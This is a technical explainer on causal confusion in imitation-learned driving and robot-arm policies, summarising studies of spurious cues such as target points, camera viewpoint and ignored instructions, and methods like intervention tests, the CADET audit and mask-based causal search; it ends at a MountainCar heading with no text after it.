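Many CARLA policies receive the route as a series of target points, map coordinates in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. These points are meant to show the car where to turn, but they also show where the lane is, because the expert's recorded path always passes through them.

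In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) noticed that leading policies completed long routes without the usual training for recovering from steering errors. To find out why, they trained two versions of the TransFuser policy. One received target points, and the other received simple commands such as "turn right", which don't indicate where the lane is. They tested both in two towns that were not in the training data.

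| Route information | Route completed | Driving score | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 56% | 32 | 0.86 |
| Commands, with training views from shifted and rotated cameras | 54% | 35 | 0.99 |
| Target points | 84% | 39 | 0.00 |

Jaeger and colleagues then forced cars out of their lanes to see what the policies planned next. The planned paths led towards the nearest target point. If that point was close, following it brought the car back to the middle of the lane and cancelled its accumulated steering error. If the point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane. During one such failure, TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate, but the part of the network that planned the path made little use of it.

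A developer could easily miss this cue because it usually improves the score. How much harm it does depends on the distance to the next point and the shape of the road in between, so average results on ordinary routes mostly reflect its benefits.

One proposed explanation was that policies follow target points because their representation of the scene is weak. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that the habit persists in TransFuser++, a successor with a stronger representation. They report two common failures:

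- When the target point is far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path breaks into disconnected pieces.
- When the point lies in the next lane, the car steers sharply towards it regardless of the traffic there. It does the same when the point lies inside an obstacle.

Both occur in clear weather and light traffic, where detecting the surroundings is easy. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to how the policy receives the route. The route is given as a single point, which doesn't specify a lane change, and the network adds that point only after it has processed the scene. Supplying the point earlier instead raised the driving score from 34 to 41 on long routes and from 85 to 87 on Bench2Drive, which supports their account. Supplying three points instead of one raised the Bench2Drive score by about two more, but the gain on long routes was smaller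 than the variation between training runs.

Weakening the cue made cars leave the route more often, because they no longer steered hard towards a target point after going astray. The target points had been compensating for the cars' poor ability to recover.

Before blaming the policy for such failures, a developer should check how the test software chooses the points. *Comfortably Stuck* explains that Bench2Drive takes both the target point and the navigation command from a single position on the route. The rule for advancing that position therefore affects every planner, whether it uses the target point or the command. If the rule differs from the one used for the training data, the planner receives targets that are at unfamiliar distances or that jump ahead instead of advancing smoothly, and the resulting errors would look like a fault in the policy.

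### Road users that should not matter

A recorded drive contains many vehicles and pedestrians that did not affect how the expert drove. Some still carry information. A row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is, and a full car park may be typical of places where the expert turned right.

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such road users affect models that forecast a self-driving car's path. Five people watched each scene from Waymo's public motion dataset and marked every road user that might influence the driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% of road users met this standard. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others and ran the models again. The correct path stayed the same because the deleted road users had not influenced the driver.

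They scored each model by the average distance between the true path and the closest of its six predicted paths. Across the models, the deletion changed this error by 0.07 to 0.23 m in a typical scene, or 25% to 38% of its original size. The error barely changed in most scenes, but in a small share it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 m.

The average error showed little of this. For the model MultiPath++, it rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m after the deletion, because predictions improved in about 43% of scenes. The average absolute change was 0.141 m. A developer who compares only the two average errors would see a 5% difference and might conclude that the irrelevant road users have almost no effect.

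The result is weaker evidence for a spurious cue than it appears, because deleting 87% of the road users leaves a nearly empty scene that may be unlike anything in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues also raise this possibility. When they deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change in error fell from 0.131 m to 0.051 m. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 m, almost three times as much.

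They also found predictions that broke the rules of the road after the deletion, as if the models had been using other vehicles, instead of the detailed map they were given, to infer where they could drive. This is the study's most specific evidence of a spurious cue, but it comes from inspecting individual scenes. The models only forecast paths from recordings, so the study doesn't establish how often the changes would cause a driving error.

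Guo and colleagues removed detected road users one at a time from the input to SparseDrive, a 2024 planner, and measured how far its plan moved. They counted a road user as relevant if its position, speed and type meant it could physically affect the car. On average, relevant road users had about 9.5 times the influence of irrelevant ones. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan by 0.048 on their relative scale, about as much as the average relevant one (0.046).

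That comparison makes SparseDrive look worse than it may be. Each test frame contained, on average, roughly 40 irrelevant road users and fewer than one relevant one. The largest of 40 values will usually be well above their average, even if all 40 are small random disturbances. A fairer test would compare the largest irrelevant influence with the largest relevant one in the same frame. The test also covered only 81 frames, and the paper's stronger results come from an artificial planner that Guo and colleagues built to contain the shortcuts. On this evidence, it is still reasonable to suspect irrelevant vehicles when a modern planner makes a maneuver with no visible cause, but they are not its usual basis for driving.

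The appearance of relevant vehicles can also matter. Codevilla and colleagues observed that their policy reacted better to vehicle models and colors that were common in its training data. A car that brakes for most vehicles but not for an unusual van may have this problem, and deleting irrelevant traffic would not reveal it.

### Camera viewpoint, background and lighting

In robot manipulation, the recording set-up is a common source of cues. A laboratory may fix a camera in one place, record a hundred demonstrations of one task, then move the camera before recording the next, so the camera's position becomes correlated with the task. Combining data from several laboratories strengthens the correlation between set-up and task, because each contributes its own tasks, cameras, tables and lamps. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action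 Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, add that the vision-language models inside VLAs learned to describe images, so they may preserve visual details irrelevant to moving an arm.

Kim and colleagues tested for this cue in LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. During training, one group of tasks appeared only from cameras on the left and another only from cameras on the right. The test swapped the views. An ordinary VLA never completed the instructed task. It scored 0.73 for instead carrying out tasks it had been trained on from that view, where zero would mean it never did so. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern for MiniVLA and for π0, the VLA in which Xing and colleagues found it on a real robot.

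Most evidence about robots and visual changes is less specific. LIBERO-Plus, an extension of LIBERO, keeps the tasks and alters their appearance. Kim and colleagues list these success rates for five existing VLAs:

| Policy | Standard tasks | New camera position | New lighting | New background | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.1% | 43.7% | 17.1% | 10.9% |
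| NORA | 87.9% | 2.2% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 12.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |

A new camera position severely degrades all five policies. The results in the other columns vary so much between policies that a developer can't assume one policy's weaknesses apply to another. For example, a new background hardly affects OpenVLA-OFT, but it costs WorldVLA more than three quarters of its successes.

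None of these figures proves that a policy used the camera position as a cue for the task. Moving a camera also changes which arm movement reaches a given point in the image, and the policy may never have learned the new relation. Recording what the robot attempts, as well as whether it succeeds, can distinguish these two explanations. A robot that gropes beside the correct object probably hasn't learned the new relation, while one that smoothly performs a different task has probably taken its task from the camera view.

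### Arm position, object position and the instruction

A robot's joint readings are the same kind of cue as a car's speed. If every demonstration uses a table of the same height, the gripper's absolute height predicts when the expert closes it, so the policy can rely less on visual information about the object. This would explain why correcting the position reading helped the policies in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* at a new table height.

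Objects that always start in the same place allow a similar shortcut. If the mug is on the left in every demonstration, reaching left and reaching for the mug produce identical training errors, so nothing in the data favors the second. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which alters the objects, layouts and instructions of the LIBERO tasks, reports that policies repeat memorized movements. A developer can check for this by swapping the mug with another object and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. If the arm goes to the mug's old place and grasps whatever is there, the policy has learned the position. If it hesitates between the two objects, the result is less clear.

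The instruction is redundant when each scene in the data comes with a single task, because the scene alone determines the expert's actions. Even with a few exceptions, a policy may still learn to ignore the instruction. If 95 of 100 demonstrations in a kitchen put the mug on the shelf and 5 put it in the sink, a policy that ignores the instruction still matches the expert's choice of task 95% of the time. The problem shows only when someone asks for the sink. A quick check is to give the robot an empty or unrelated instruction. If it carries on with the usual task, it has probably taken that task from the scene.

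### When history helps

Giving a policy as few inputs as possible would deprive it of information it needs. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other vehicles are moving, and Codevilla and colleagues point out that without its own speed a policy can't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

Removing a suspect input can also damage the rest of the network. When Tang and colleagues first split their planner into two branches, its displacement error rose from 0.57 m to 0.62 m. They attribute the increase to the branch without motion information, where moving objects became blurred because the network could no longer correct for the car's own movement. However, the planner's collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%.

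*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, have the opposite fault of depending too little on their past actions. A developer who blames history and removes it from such a policy would make the fault worse. Wen and colleagues' measurement can help distinguish the two faults. Actions that are much more predictable from the past than the expert's suggest copying, while actions that are much less predictable may mean the policy is failing to carry through what it has started.

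The type of policy therefore affects which cue to test first. For a driving policy that receives speed or several frames, past motion is the natural cue to test first, particularly if the car fails when it should start or stop. For a VLA trained on data from many laboratories, the camera and the scene are better first choices.

### Evidence from deployed vehicles

The driving failures described above all come from simulators and recorded drives. None comes from an official investigation of a deployed vehicle or a company's account of an incident on public roads. Bansal and colleagues did run their policy on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they had trained it with its past motion hidden half of the time.

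A deployed car that waits at a green light looks like a simulated car with a restart failure, but it might instead have missed the change of light, or a hand-written safety rule might have held it back. Investigators can't determine the cause from video of the incident. To attribute the behavior to causal confusion, they would need to know that an imitation-trained policy chose the action and what inputs it received. They would then need to change only the suspected cue in those inputs and find that the action changed.

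## Testing a suspected cue by changing the input

To find out whether a policy relies on a suspected cue, a developer changes that cue in the policy's input, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the action changes. This is an intervention on the policy. The developer can run the trained network on any edited input, but the recordings can't show what the expert would have done if a cue such as a brake light had been set by hand.

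Four images are enough to test the car that brakes when its brake light is on. The developer takes one image with a pedestrian in the road and one of a clear road, then edits the dashboard to make two versions of each, one with the light on and one with it off.

| Image | Correct action | Policy that copies the light | Policy that detects hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | Brake | Brakes | Brakes |
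| Pedestrian, light off | Brake | Drives on | Brakes |
| Clear road, light on | Drive on | Brakes | Drives on |
| Clear road, light off | Drive on | Drives on | Drives on |

The two policies act differently only in the middle two rows, which account for about 2% of the recorded steps in the earlier example.

### How to run the test

1. Choose one cue and write down how a correct policy's action should change with it. Changing the brake light should have no effect. Inserting a pedestrian in the car's path should make the plan slower or bend it away.
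2. Remove the cue, swap it for a different version, or insert it where it was absent.
3. Check that the edit changed the cue and left everything else alone.
4. Run the policy on both versions. If it generates actions from random noise, use the same noise both times, or the comparison will include chance differences.
5. Measure how far the action moved and in which direction, and compare this with the change written down in the first step. Repeat the test in many scenes.

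The edit is cleanest in a simulator. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) deletes the objects in a CARLA scene one at a time, leaving the rest unchanged, and uses the resulting change in driving as the reference for how much each object matters. With recorded drives, a developer has to edit the camera images or the planner's internal list of detected objects, and either edit can leave traces that affect the policy.

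Removing objects one at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. If two obstacles would each make the car stop, it still stops when either one is removed, so both look irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting from an empty scene and adding one object at a time, which shows that either obstacle alone is enough to stop the car.

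Adding objects has the opposite weakness. An added object may matter only when another is present. For example, an oncoming car matters when a parked van blocks the lane, because the driver must wait before pulling out, but it may change nothing on an otherwise empty road. If a developer suspects either problem, the safest approach is to change the two objects separately and then together.

Spurious cues can also carry the same information, as the speed reading and the shift between camera frames do, so a developer should change related cues together as well as separately.

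### Comparing the change with the correct one

A policy can respond strongly to an edit and still respond wrongly. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into driving scenes and finds that some planners barely change their path and drive into the danger area. Others change it substantially, but in the wrong direction or not far enough. A developer who measured only the size of the change would count the second group as responsive to hazards.

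In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to six publicly released driving policies. They painted out a pedestrian near the car's path in real camera images, then compared the paths each policy planned for the next 2.5 seconds with and without the pedestrian. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones, so most of the edits worked. To measure the effect of the painting itself, they also painted patches onto empty road, which had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

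For comparison, Yang and colleagues also darkened and tinted the whole image to resemble night, leaving the pedestrian visible. For all six policies, removing the pedestrian moved the plan less than half as far as changing the lighting did. They treat the lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan, which is debatable because careful drivers slow down at night. But three of the policies planned to drive 12% to 37% faster in the dark version, so caution can't explain their results.

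They then checked whether the plans moved away from the pedestrian. In 787 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. They counted a response as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) qualified.

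A weakness of this figure is that it relies on false speeds. The car was standing still in most of the recorded scenes, so Yang and colleagues gave the policies speeds of 4 and 8 m/s to create enough dangerous cases. The images still came from a stationary car, so they would conflict with the false speed for a policy that receives several frames. At the recorded speeds, one of the 53 dangerous cases counted as avoidance, which is the same rate but from a very small sample.

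Policies differ in how much any edit changes their output, so a baseline is useful for judging the effect of a particular edit. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the change in the plan when all the cameras go blank. It tests driving models that write a reason for each plan. The test removes the object named in the reason, then runs the model again to get a new reason and plan. If the reason changes but the plan changes little compared with the baseline, the written reason is poor evidence of what determined the plan.

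The number of scenes needed depends on the question. For every policy, Yang and colleagues needed no more than 14 frames to establish that the lighting had more influence than the pedestrian. They estimated that establishing whether a policy responded to danger at all took between 57 and 1,326 frames, because few frames contained a pedestrian who required a reaction. A test for a cue that should have no effect therefore often needs few scenes, while a test for a response that should occur needs scenes selected for it.

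### Crossed tests for robot policies

In the four-image test, the informative images are the ones in which the pedestrian and the light disagree. A crossed test creates the same kind of disagreement between a robot's task and a cue. Gerigk and colleagues divide what the policy receives into three parts:

- T, the task that the instruction specifies
- U, the visual information needed to carry it out, such as where the bowl is
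- Z, an irrelevant visual cue, such as the camera's position

The intended policy chooses its action from U and T, while a confused one uses U and Z. They would behave identically in training, where each task comes with its own cue, but differently in the crossed test, which swaps the cues.

A new camera position would also separate the task from its cue, but the policy might then fail because the view was unfamiliar. In a crossed test, the policy was trained on both the instruction and the view, and only their combination is new.

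The shortcut rate is the share of crossed-test episodes in which the policy attempts the task associated with the cue. In their LIBERO experiment, Gerigk and colleagues counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl location when it first closed. They trained each policy three times on the same two tasks, filmed from very different viewpoints, and ran 40 rollouts of each combination of task and viewpoint after each training run.

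| Policy | Success with the usual view | Success in the crossed test | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5, a later version of π0 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA without pretraining on actions | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, but it succeeded in only 10% of crossed episodes. In the other 90%, it completed neither the instructed task nor the one that went with the view, though it may have reached for the right bowl and missed. A developer needs both rates to judge a policy, because a policy that never moved would also have a shortcut rate of 0%.

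The intermediate rates are hard to interpret. With only two bowl locations, a policy that reached at random would have a shortcut rate of about 50%, so a rate of 45% could reflect confusion about the view or just poor control. The 17% figure had a standard deviation of 28 points across the three training runs, which is consistent with one run near 50% and two near zero. A developer who trained that policy only once might have found a serious fault or none.

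The result also depends on the cue. In a second simulation, the robot had to put a block on a left or right mat, with a brown background for one task and a white background for the other. With the usual pairing, π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA succeeded 94% to 98% of the time. In the crossed test, π0 and π0.5 followed the background every time. SmolVLA never followed it, but succeeded in only 5% of episodes.

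On a real two-armed robot, Gerigk and colleagues first used a cup's color as the cue. SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of crossed trials and never followed the color. They then trained it on demonstrations in which a blue towel also appeared in the background of one task. Success in the crossed test fell to 47.5%, and the shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. These figures come from one training run and 40 crossed trials per condition, but they are enough to show that a policy with a shortcut rate of 0% on one cue can still follow others. The color and the towel changed together in the second test, so a developer would have to change each one alone to separate their effects.

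### Changing the instruction

A developer can also keep the scene fixed and change the instruction. This requires no new cameras or objects, and a policy that follows instructions should change its behavior.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several VLAs an empty instruction in simulated LIBERO tasks. In the object tasks, the robot picks up and places various objects. The goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the goal.

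| Policy | Object tasks, normal instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, normal instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | not reported | not reported |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction for the object tasks, so it must be identifying the task from the scene. The goal tasks show that the same policy can use an instruction when the scene doesn't identify the task. A policy that always pursued the same one of the ten goals would succeed about 10% of the time. The policies scored about 10% or lower without an instruction, and above 90% with one.

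SmolVLA failed all 500 object episodes without an instruction. Another copy of SmolVLA, trained for the easy tasks in the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded 82% of the time without an instruction and 85% with one. The network design alone therefore doesn't determine how much a policy depends on the instruction, so a developer has to test the particular policy that will be deployed.

A policy might fail on an empty instruction because the input is unusual. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length. π0.5 completed 12 of 150 goal-task episodes with the filler and 139 of 150 with the true instruction. The filler result is close to the result with no instruction, so π0.5 probably didn't fail just because the instruction was empty.

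When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 runs. With the ordinary instruction, the rate was 86.7%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. They conclude that the policy doesn't follow the meaning of instructions. The result shows that the word "not" had no useful effect, but not that the policy ignores language. "Do not pick up the cup" still names the cup and the action, and demonstrations of a robot correctly doing nothing are presumably rare. A policy that matched familiar words to familiar movements would behave the same way.

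A more informative test instructs the robot to do a different task that is possible in the same scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built 50 such tasks from LIBERO scenes. π0.5's gripper touched the newly named object in 30.8% of episodes and the object from the original training task in 65.6%. It completed the new task in 13.2% of episodes and the original task in 60.9%.

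These failures could mean that the policy can't perform the new task, whatever it attends to. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the original object from the scene in one group of tasks while keeping the new instructions. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%, and for π0.5 it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies could therefore do more of the new tasks than they had completed, and the original object had been drawing them away from those tasks. Removing an unrelated object as a control would show how much of the improvement came from a less cluttered table.

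The two studies reached different conclusions about how much the instruction can redirect π0.5. Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in a fixed scene and found no significant difference in where the gripper ended up. They conclude that the policy needs an object name to start the task, but that the name doesn't affect where the gripper goes. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially for one group of tasks with only 60 runs. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5's grasps were split between the old object and the new one after the instruction changed, which suggests that the instruction has a weak effect.

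Their success rates for π0.5 without an instruction also differ. Fang and colleagues report 56.6% on the object tasks and 10.2% on the goal tasks, while Grant and colleagues report 31.6% and 5.8%. Grant and colleagues started all 50 episodes of each task from the same layout, which may explain the difference. If a policy does unusually badly from that layout, repeating it 50 times measures success there precisely but underestimates success across layouts.

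A robot that responds to a changed instruction may still have a faulty policy. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that use the instruction to select a familiar movement but don't locate the object in the image. Such a policy passes a changed-instruction test as long as every object is in its usual place. A developer can find the fault by moving the object while keeping the instruction the same.

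### CADET, an automatic audit of driving planners

Crossed tests work well if the developer already has a cue in mind. But a driving scene can contain dozens of detected road users, any of which might affect the plan. Guo and colleagues built CADET to test all of them in a trained planner without changing its weights. CADET combines two numbers for each object.

CADET first computes each object's influence on the plan. It removes the object from the planner's internal list of detected objects, reruns the planning part of the network, and measures how far the plan moves. It then divides this distance by the largest such distance in the same frame, so influence runs from 0 to 1.

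The second is relevance, an estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car:

relevance = detection confidence × max(path overlap, urgency) × class weight

Path overlap measures how much the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the car's path. Urgency is 1 minus the ratio of the time to collision to a fixed maximum, with negative values set to zero, so it is close to 1 when a collision is imminent. The class weight is higher for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

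Guo and colleagues calculate relevance from positions and speeds because the training data may not reveal that a cue is spurious. If drivers in every recording slowed down near a mailbox, no statistic from those recordings could distinguish the mailbox from a real cause, but geometry provides evidence from outside them.

CADET's score is high if an object has a lot of influence and little relevance:

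score = influence × (1 − relevance)

The full version multiplies this by a stability term, which raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain. Estimating that variation requires repeated measurements, which a single-frame audit lacks. CADET flags an object if its score exceeds 0.5. A gate sets the score to zero for any object with a relevance of 0.6 or more, so that object is not flagged.

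Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 synthetic scenes with a mock planner, a simple program that brakes for real hazards. They deliberately added two faults, making it also brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The table shows how to calculate the score from the average influence and relevance of each kind of object.

| Object | Influence | Relevance | Score before the gate | Result for an average object |
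|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | Protected |
| Pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.14 | Protected |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged |

The mailbox scores 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, well above the threshold. The billboard's average is misleading because the mock planner responds to billboards only in sunny scenes, about a third of the total. If nearly all of the influence comes from those scenes, a billboard in a sunny scene has an influence of about 0.75, and CADET flags it.

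The gate makes no difference in this version of the score. Influence can't exceed 1, so an object with a relevance of 0.6 can score at most 0.4, which is already below the threshold. The gate can matter only when the stability term raises the score.

In the test with planted faults, 95% of the objects CADET flagged were spurious (precision), and it found 89% of the spurious objects (recall). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone gave an F1 of 0.50. That method found slightly more of the spurious objects, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong, mostly because real hazards also have a lot of influence.

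This test favors CADET because the mock planner brakes for objects that are about to enter the car's path or collide with it, and the relevance formula uses the same quantities. In another artificial test, Guo and colleagues made half of the spurious objects look physically plausible. Combining influence with relevance gave an F1 of 0.67, lower than the 0.77 for influence alone. Adding the stability term raised it to 0.89. Relevance therefore helps most when spurious objects are clearly outside the car's path.

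### The audit of a real planner

The SparseDrive results described earlier come from a CADET audit of 81 nuScenes frames, in which relevant road users had on average about 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. CADET flagged 1.63 road users per frame, compared with 2.26 when it used influence alone.

Some of these flags may result from how CADET scales influence. The most influential road user in a frame always has an influence of 1, even if removing it barely moves the plan. If that road user is irrelevant, its score is close to 1 and CADET flags it. The 81 frames contained only 64 clearly relevant road users, so at least 17 frames had none. In most of those frames, CADET would have flagged something whether or not SparseDrive had a fault. Requiring a minimum change in the plan, such as 10 cm, before flagging a road user would prevent this.

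CADET can also act on its flags while the planner is running, by removing the flagged objects from the planner's list and rerunning the planner. Guo and colleagues call this test-time causal masking. With SparseDrive, masking raised the average displacement error from 0.89 m to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Masking by influence alone raised them to 0.99 m and 0.16%.

Guo and colleagues attribute the small rise in displacement error to the metric, which they consider a poor measure of whether a planner uses the right causes. Earlier results support their view of the metric but don't show that the masking helped. The error would also rise a little if the masked objects had been slightly useful to the planner. Closed-loop tests could distinguish these explanations, but Guo and colleagues leave them to future work.

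The audit also reset SparseDrive's memory before each frame. This made the measurements repeatable but excluded anything the planner carries over from earlier frames, so the audit can't detect the copycat problem.

### Objects that matter without being in the way

Suppose a bus has stopped at the kerb, outside the car's path, so its path overlap and urgency are both near zero. The class weight can't help, because it multiplies a number close to zero. A careful driver would still slow down, because a passenger might step out from behind the bus.

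If a planner has learned this, the bus might have an influence of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.05. Its score is then 0.76, and CADET flags it as spurious. But the expert would have driven faster without the bus, so the bus is a true cause of the expert's action. The same problem arises with a warning sign, or with a row of cars stopped in the next lane for someone the camera can't see.

Masking makes this kind of mistake dangerous, because the car then drives as if the bus were not there. In the synthetic scenes, CADET also occasionally flagged a moving hazard, a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in, because the formula did not yet count it as a threat. A flag is best treated as a candidate for review. Human drivers can judge whether an object would have affected their driving, as the labelers did for Roelofs and colleagues' forecasting study.

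### Inputs that could not occur

CADET replaces a vehicle's entry in the planner's list of detections with zeros, which the planner may never have received in training. If the vehicle were really absent, another detection would take its place in the list. Any change in the plan could therefore be a reaction to the unfamiliar zeros rather than to the missing vehicle.

In the SparseDrive results, zeroing an irrelevant road user typically moved the plan very little, which is some reassurance that zeros are not disruptive in themselves. They could still move the plan a lot in particular frames, and those are the frames the audit picks out. A developer can repeat the test on flagged objects with a different replacement, such as the average entry, and discard any flag that depends on the replacement.

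Deleting too little is another risk. A pedestrian painted out of the front camera's image may still appear in a side camera's, so Yang and colleagues used only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in no other view. For the policy that also used lidar, a laser scanner, they deleted the matching laser points as well.

### Choosing a probe that the repair did not define

Guo and colleagues measure whether a planner still depends on irrelevant objects after masking. They alter those objects and calculate a stability index, equal to 1 minus the average change in the plan. The result depends heavily on how they choose the objects.

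One of the probes alters the objects that a formula rates as having near-zero relevance. CADET uses the same formula to decide what to mask. If a mask removes every object rated irrelevant, the probe has nothing left to alter, so the plan can't change and the index is a perfect 1.00. This would happen with any planner, even if the ratings were wrong.

Guo and colleagues recognised the problem and added a probe that inserts new objects, chosen without the formula. The difference is clearest for a mock planner with strong spurious reliance:

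| Mask | Stability, probe based on the formula | Stability, inserted objects | Correct responses to real hazards | Share of objects masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | none |
| CADET | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 13% |
| High influence only | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Low relevance only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 67% |

CADET reduced the planner's sensitivity to irrelevant objects by 97% when measured with the first probe (from 0.33 to 0.01), but by only 62% when measured with the second (from 0.21 to 0.08). A developer who used only the first probe would have thought that the fault had almost disappeared.

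The column for real hazards is just as important, because a planner that ignored all traffic would score perfectly on the stability index. Masking every influential object made the planner more stable, but its correct responses fell from 66% to 10%.

Masking everything of low relevance does well on all of these measures, and better than CADET on stability. But 72% of the objects it removed in the synthetic scenes had never affected the planner, so it doesn't identify which cues the planner was using. It also relies entirely on the relevance formula, which would be wrong for a case like the stopped bus, and these scenes contain no such case.

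For the real SparseDrive frames, Guo and colleagues had only the probe based on the formula. Masking raised stability from 0.887 to 0.896, which they describe as an upper bound on the true effect. A better test would insert objects into real frames, or have people who haven't seen CADET's ratings label the irrelevant objects.

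## Searching for the true causes when no cue is suspected

Changing one cue at a time works only if the developer has thought of the right cue. If none of the candidates has any effect, the developer can treat every input as a possible cause of the expert's action and search over combinations of inputs. De Haan and colleagues developed such a search alongside their brake-light example. They trained one policy that can run on any subset of its inputs, then used rollouts or asked the expert questions to find the subset that works best.

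### One policy for every subset of inputs

Suppose the observation X consists of n separate factors, such as position, speed and the state of a brake light. Each factor either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2^n possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues write each set as a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones in which a 1 marks a cause. Three factors give 8 masks, and 30 factors give more than a billion.

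Training a separate policy for each mask quickly becomes impossible, so they train a single network f:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, which sets every factor with a 0 in the mask to zero. The network also receives the mask, because a zero would otherwise be ambiguous. In MountainCar, for example, the car has zero velocity whenever it changes direction, and the network has to distinguish this from a velocity that the mask has hidden.

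Training minimises the average, over recorded pairs (X, A) and random masks G, of

loss(f(X ⊙ G, G), A)

where A is the expert's action. The loss is squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability, for discrete ones. All masks are equally likely, so a random mask hides each factor half of the time. The network therefore learns to act on many different sets of inputs. It may copy the brake light when the light is visible, but with the light masked it has to use the pedestrian.

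Neither this training nor a test on held-out recordings reveals which mask is right, so the next stage needs information from outside the recordings.

### Two ways to compare the masks

De Haan and colleagues call the next stage targeted intervention. To avoid trying every mask, they assume that each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

score(G) = b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ

This leaves n + 1 numbers to estimate instead of 2^n. A positive weight means that including the factor tends to improve the result.

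The first version, policy execution, runs the masked policies:

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Draw a mask that includes factor i with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)). The temperature τ controls how strongly the search favors factors with high weights.
3. Run the policy with this mask for one episode and record the return, which is the total reward.
4. Refit the weights by linear regression on all the masks and returns so far.
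5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of episodes, then return the mask that includes only the factors with positive weights.

In these rollouts, a policy earns a poor return if its mask leaves it relying on the brake light. The developer needs only the return from each episode, but must have a way to measure it. Some masks will hide the pedestrian from the policy, so a developer of driving policies would have to run this search in a simulator.

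The second version queries the expert:

1. Run the mixture policy π_mix, which averages the policies for random masks, and store the states it reaches.
2. For each state X, compute the disagreement, which is the average over masks of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X)). Here π_G is the policy with mask G, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the most disagreement.
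4. Draw masks as in the first version, score each by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers, and refit the weights.
5. Return the mask that includes only the factors with positive weights.

The score in step 4 has to be the negative of the prediction error. The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, so following it literally would favor the masks with the largest error.

In the braking example, the masked policies would disagree strongly about an image with a pedestrian and an unlit brake light, which is one of the two informative cases in the four-image test. The search can therefore find this case even if no one suspects the light.

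### A worked example with MountainCar

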